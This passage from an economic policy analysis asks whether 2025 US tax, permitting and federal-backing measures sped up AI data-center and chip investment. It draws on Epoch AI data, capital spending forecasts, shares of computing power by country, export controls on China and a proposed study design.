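($100 billion − $36 billion) × 0.21 ≈ $13.4 billion

Most of this tax saving is in effect a loan, because the company has used up deductions that would have lowered its taxes in later years. If money is worth 8 percent a year to the company, the lasting gain is about $2.1 billion, equivalent to a 2 percent discount on the servers.

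Chip sales have grown 2.5x a year. At that rate, companies would gain about eight days of growth if they responded only to the discount and bought 2 percent more computing power, or about seven weeks if they spent all $13.4 billion on more servers. Either response would raise the level of spending but would not permanently raise its growth rate.

An early deduction may help companies that are short of cash more than the 2 percent figure implies, because they have to borrow or cut other spending to buy more chips. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, which owned most of the world's AI computing power, would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. A deduction is worth little at first to a company with no profits to tax, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were losing money in 2025, although the owners of the chips they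 rent could have passed on some of the benefit.

The timing does not suggest a large effect, however. The government allowed a full write-off through 2022, then cut it to 80 percent in 2023 and 60 percent in 2024. Chip sales surged in 2023 even though the tax break shrank that year. They have grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, with no visible acceleration after Congress restored the full write-off in July 2025.

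Companies' spending plans give a rough upper limit on the tax law's effect in 2025. At the start of the year, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon forecast combined capital spending of about $238 billion. By October, their forecasts had risen by about a fifth, to about $288 billion. Even if the tax law had caused the whole increase, which is unlikely given the demand the companies reported from cloud customers, the effect would be small compared with a yearly growth factor of 2.5x.

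More money would also not have bought many more chips, because by 2026 manufacturers could not make enough to meet demand, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) from CNAS, a Washington think tank. The tax break may have affected the supply of chips mainly by moving some from other countries to the United States, the only place where the full write-off applies.

### Expectations and federal backing

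Companies may also invest before any rule has changed, because they expect lenient rules. This would weaken the lead-time test, because the lead time would then begin at the election of 5 November 2024, or earlier if companies expected Trump to win. Buildings that took 16 months from the election would have opened in March 2026. The plans for Hyperion and for xAI's expansion in Memphis both became public within weeks of the election.

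Some companies have linked their plans to the administration's goals. Anthropic presented its $50 billion data center plan of November 2025 as support for "American AI leadership", according to The Real Deal's *Anthropic lines up $50B data center spree* (2025). This is weak evidence that policy motivated the plan, because a company that wants permits and grid connections has good reason to praise the government regardless of why it invested. Anthropic's revenue was also growing rapidly, which is another possible reason for the investment.

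A better test would be whether companies started projects that made sense only under lenient rules. Colossus 2 comes closest, because its power supply depended on tolerant regulators, but the first it relied on were state regulators in Mississippi. The other large projects that began soon after the election resemble earlier ones such as New Carlisle and Abilene, so the election's effect is hard to see.

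The third argument is that federal backing helps companies raise money. Stargate is the obvious example, since its partners announced $500 billion of investment with the president beside them. But the announcement included no federal funding, and money did not follow quickly. More than half a year later, the venture still had no contracts for new buildings, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers*.

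Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* later found construction under way across Stargate's seven US sites. But in Epoch AI's June 2026 data, the six sites other than Abilene had no working chips at their latest observation. If the president's support helped to finance those six sites, the effect on compute will come mainly in 2027 and later. Epoch AI's study of Anthropic's construction plans concluded in August 2026 that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth, so easier access to money may not have been what companies needed most.

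### The US share of new computing power

If US policy had a large effect, computing power should have grown faster in the United States than elsewhere after early 2025. Epoch AI estimated each country's share from customs records, which is possible because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan and then ship them abroad. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. According to Epoch AI, China's share includes chips made in China.

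The US share seems to have risen recently. Yam News, a Taiwanese news site, relays an Epoch AI figure of 78 percent for the first half of 2026. The share for the years before that can be worked out roughly. At the 2.5x trend, chip makers would have sold about 13 million H100e in the first half of 2026, on top of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025. If the 72 percent covers the whole period to mid-2026, the US share before 2026 was:

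(0.72 × 33 million − 0.78 × 13 million) ÷ 20 million ≈ 68 percent

A rise from 68 to 78 percent would give the United States about 15 percent more new computing power than at the old share, equal to eight weeks of growth at 2.5x a year. But Yam News also cites an earlier Epoch AI estimate that the country held about 75 percent of the world's leading AI capacity at the end of 2025. If that is the right starting point, the share barely moved. Neither comparison shows whether the change began in early 2025, when the policy shifted, or a year later.

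A higher US share could also come entirely from lower sales to China. Suppose that of every 100 units of computing power, 70 go to the United States, 12 to China and 18 to other countries. If export controls block the sale of 7 of China's 12 units, the US share rises from 70 percent to 75 percent (70 ÷ 93), even though the United States gets no additional chips.

In April 2025 the US government required a licence to sell the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls on China. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Nvidia's official exports to China then paused, and Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's largest source of AI computing power. China is therefore a poor control group, because a control group should show what would have happened without the policy, and US policy was itself holding down China's purchases.

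Huawei could not make up the difference. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, partly because export controls restrict its access to manufacturing equipment and foreign memory. China therefore also depends more on weaker chips. According to Yam News, it has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 percent of their computing power.

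The Chinese figures are less reliable, too. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound because China discloses little. Smuggling adds some uncertainty. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At $37,000 per chip, the $3.2 billion difference would buy at most 86,000 Blackwells, or about 215,000 H100e. That is just over 1 percent of world sales in those years, so smuggling on this scale would not change the comparison much.

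Countries that can buy US chips freely, such as Japan or Britain, would make a better comparison. They are still not ideal, because the same few American companies decide how many chips to install in each country. If a company moved chips from Britain to Texas to claim the tax deduction, the difference between the US and Britain would grow by twice the number moved, even though the company's total stayed the same.

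### A study that could measure the effect

To measure a policy's effect, researchers would need to compare investments that the policy affected with similar ones it didn't affect. They should date each investment by its chip order or construction contract, not by the site's opening. Most of this information is private, but tax authorities, lenders and chip makers have much of it.

The tax law offers the best opportunity. Equipment under contracts signed before 20 January 2025 did not qualify for the new deduction, nor does equipment used mainly abroad. Researchers could therefore compare the same company's orders for US and foreign data centers before and after the law:

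effect = growth in US orders ÷ growth in foreign orders

If US orders grew 3x and foreign orders 2.5x, the ratio of US to foreign growth would be 1.2. Researchers would then have to check whether the company bought more chips in total or only changed where it put them, and correct for the withdrawal of the diffusion rule, which made foreign orders easier at about the same time. Comparing companies with and without taxable profits would help, because only the profitable ones gained cash immediately.

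To measure the effect on permits, researchers could compare projects that needed a federal approval with those that needed only state and local ones. If the July 2025 order worked, the time from application to approval should have fallen for the projects that needed federal approval and stayed about the same for the others. The effect of expectations is harder to isolate. Researchers could check whether companies enlarged their plans in the weeks after the election, and whether they did so more for projects with difficult permits.

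The study would also have to allow for plans that companies already had, such as Microsoft's plan, announced on 3 January 2025, to spend about $80 billion on AI data centers in that fiscal year. Power supply differs greatly between regions and can delay a project by years, whatever the federal rules. Local opposition can block a project altogether, as in Lordstown, Ohio, which banned future data centers after OpenAI's partners had started building there.

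Public data on chip sales are too imprecise to replace company records for this purpose. The tax calculation suggests an effect of 2 to 13 percent on purchases, but estimates of chip sales can be wrong by a factor of 1.5.
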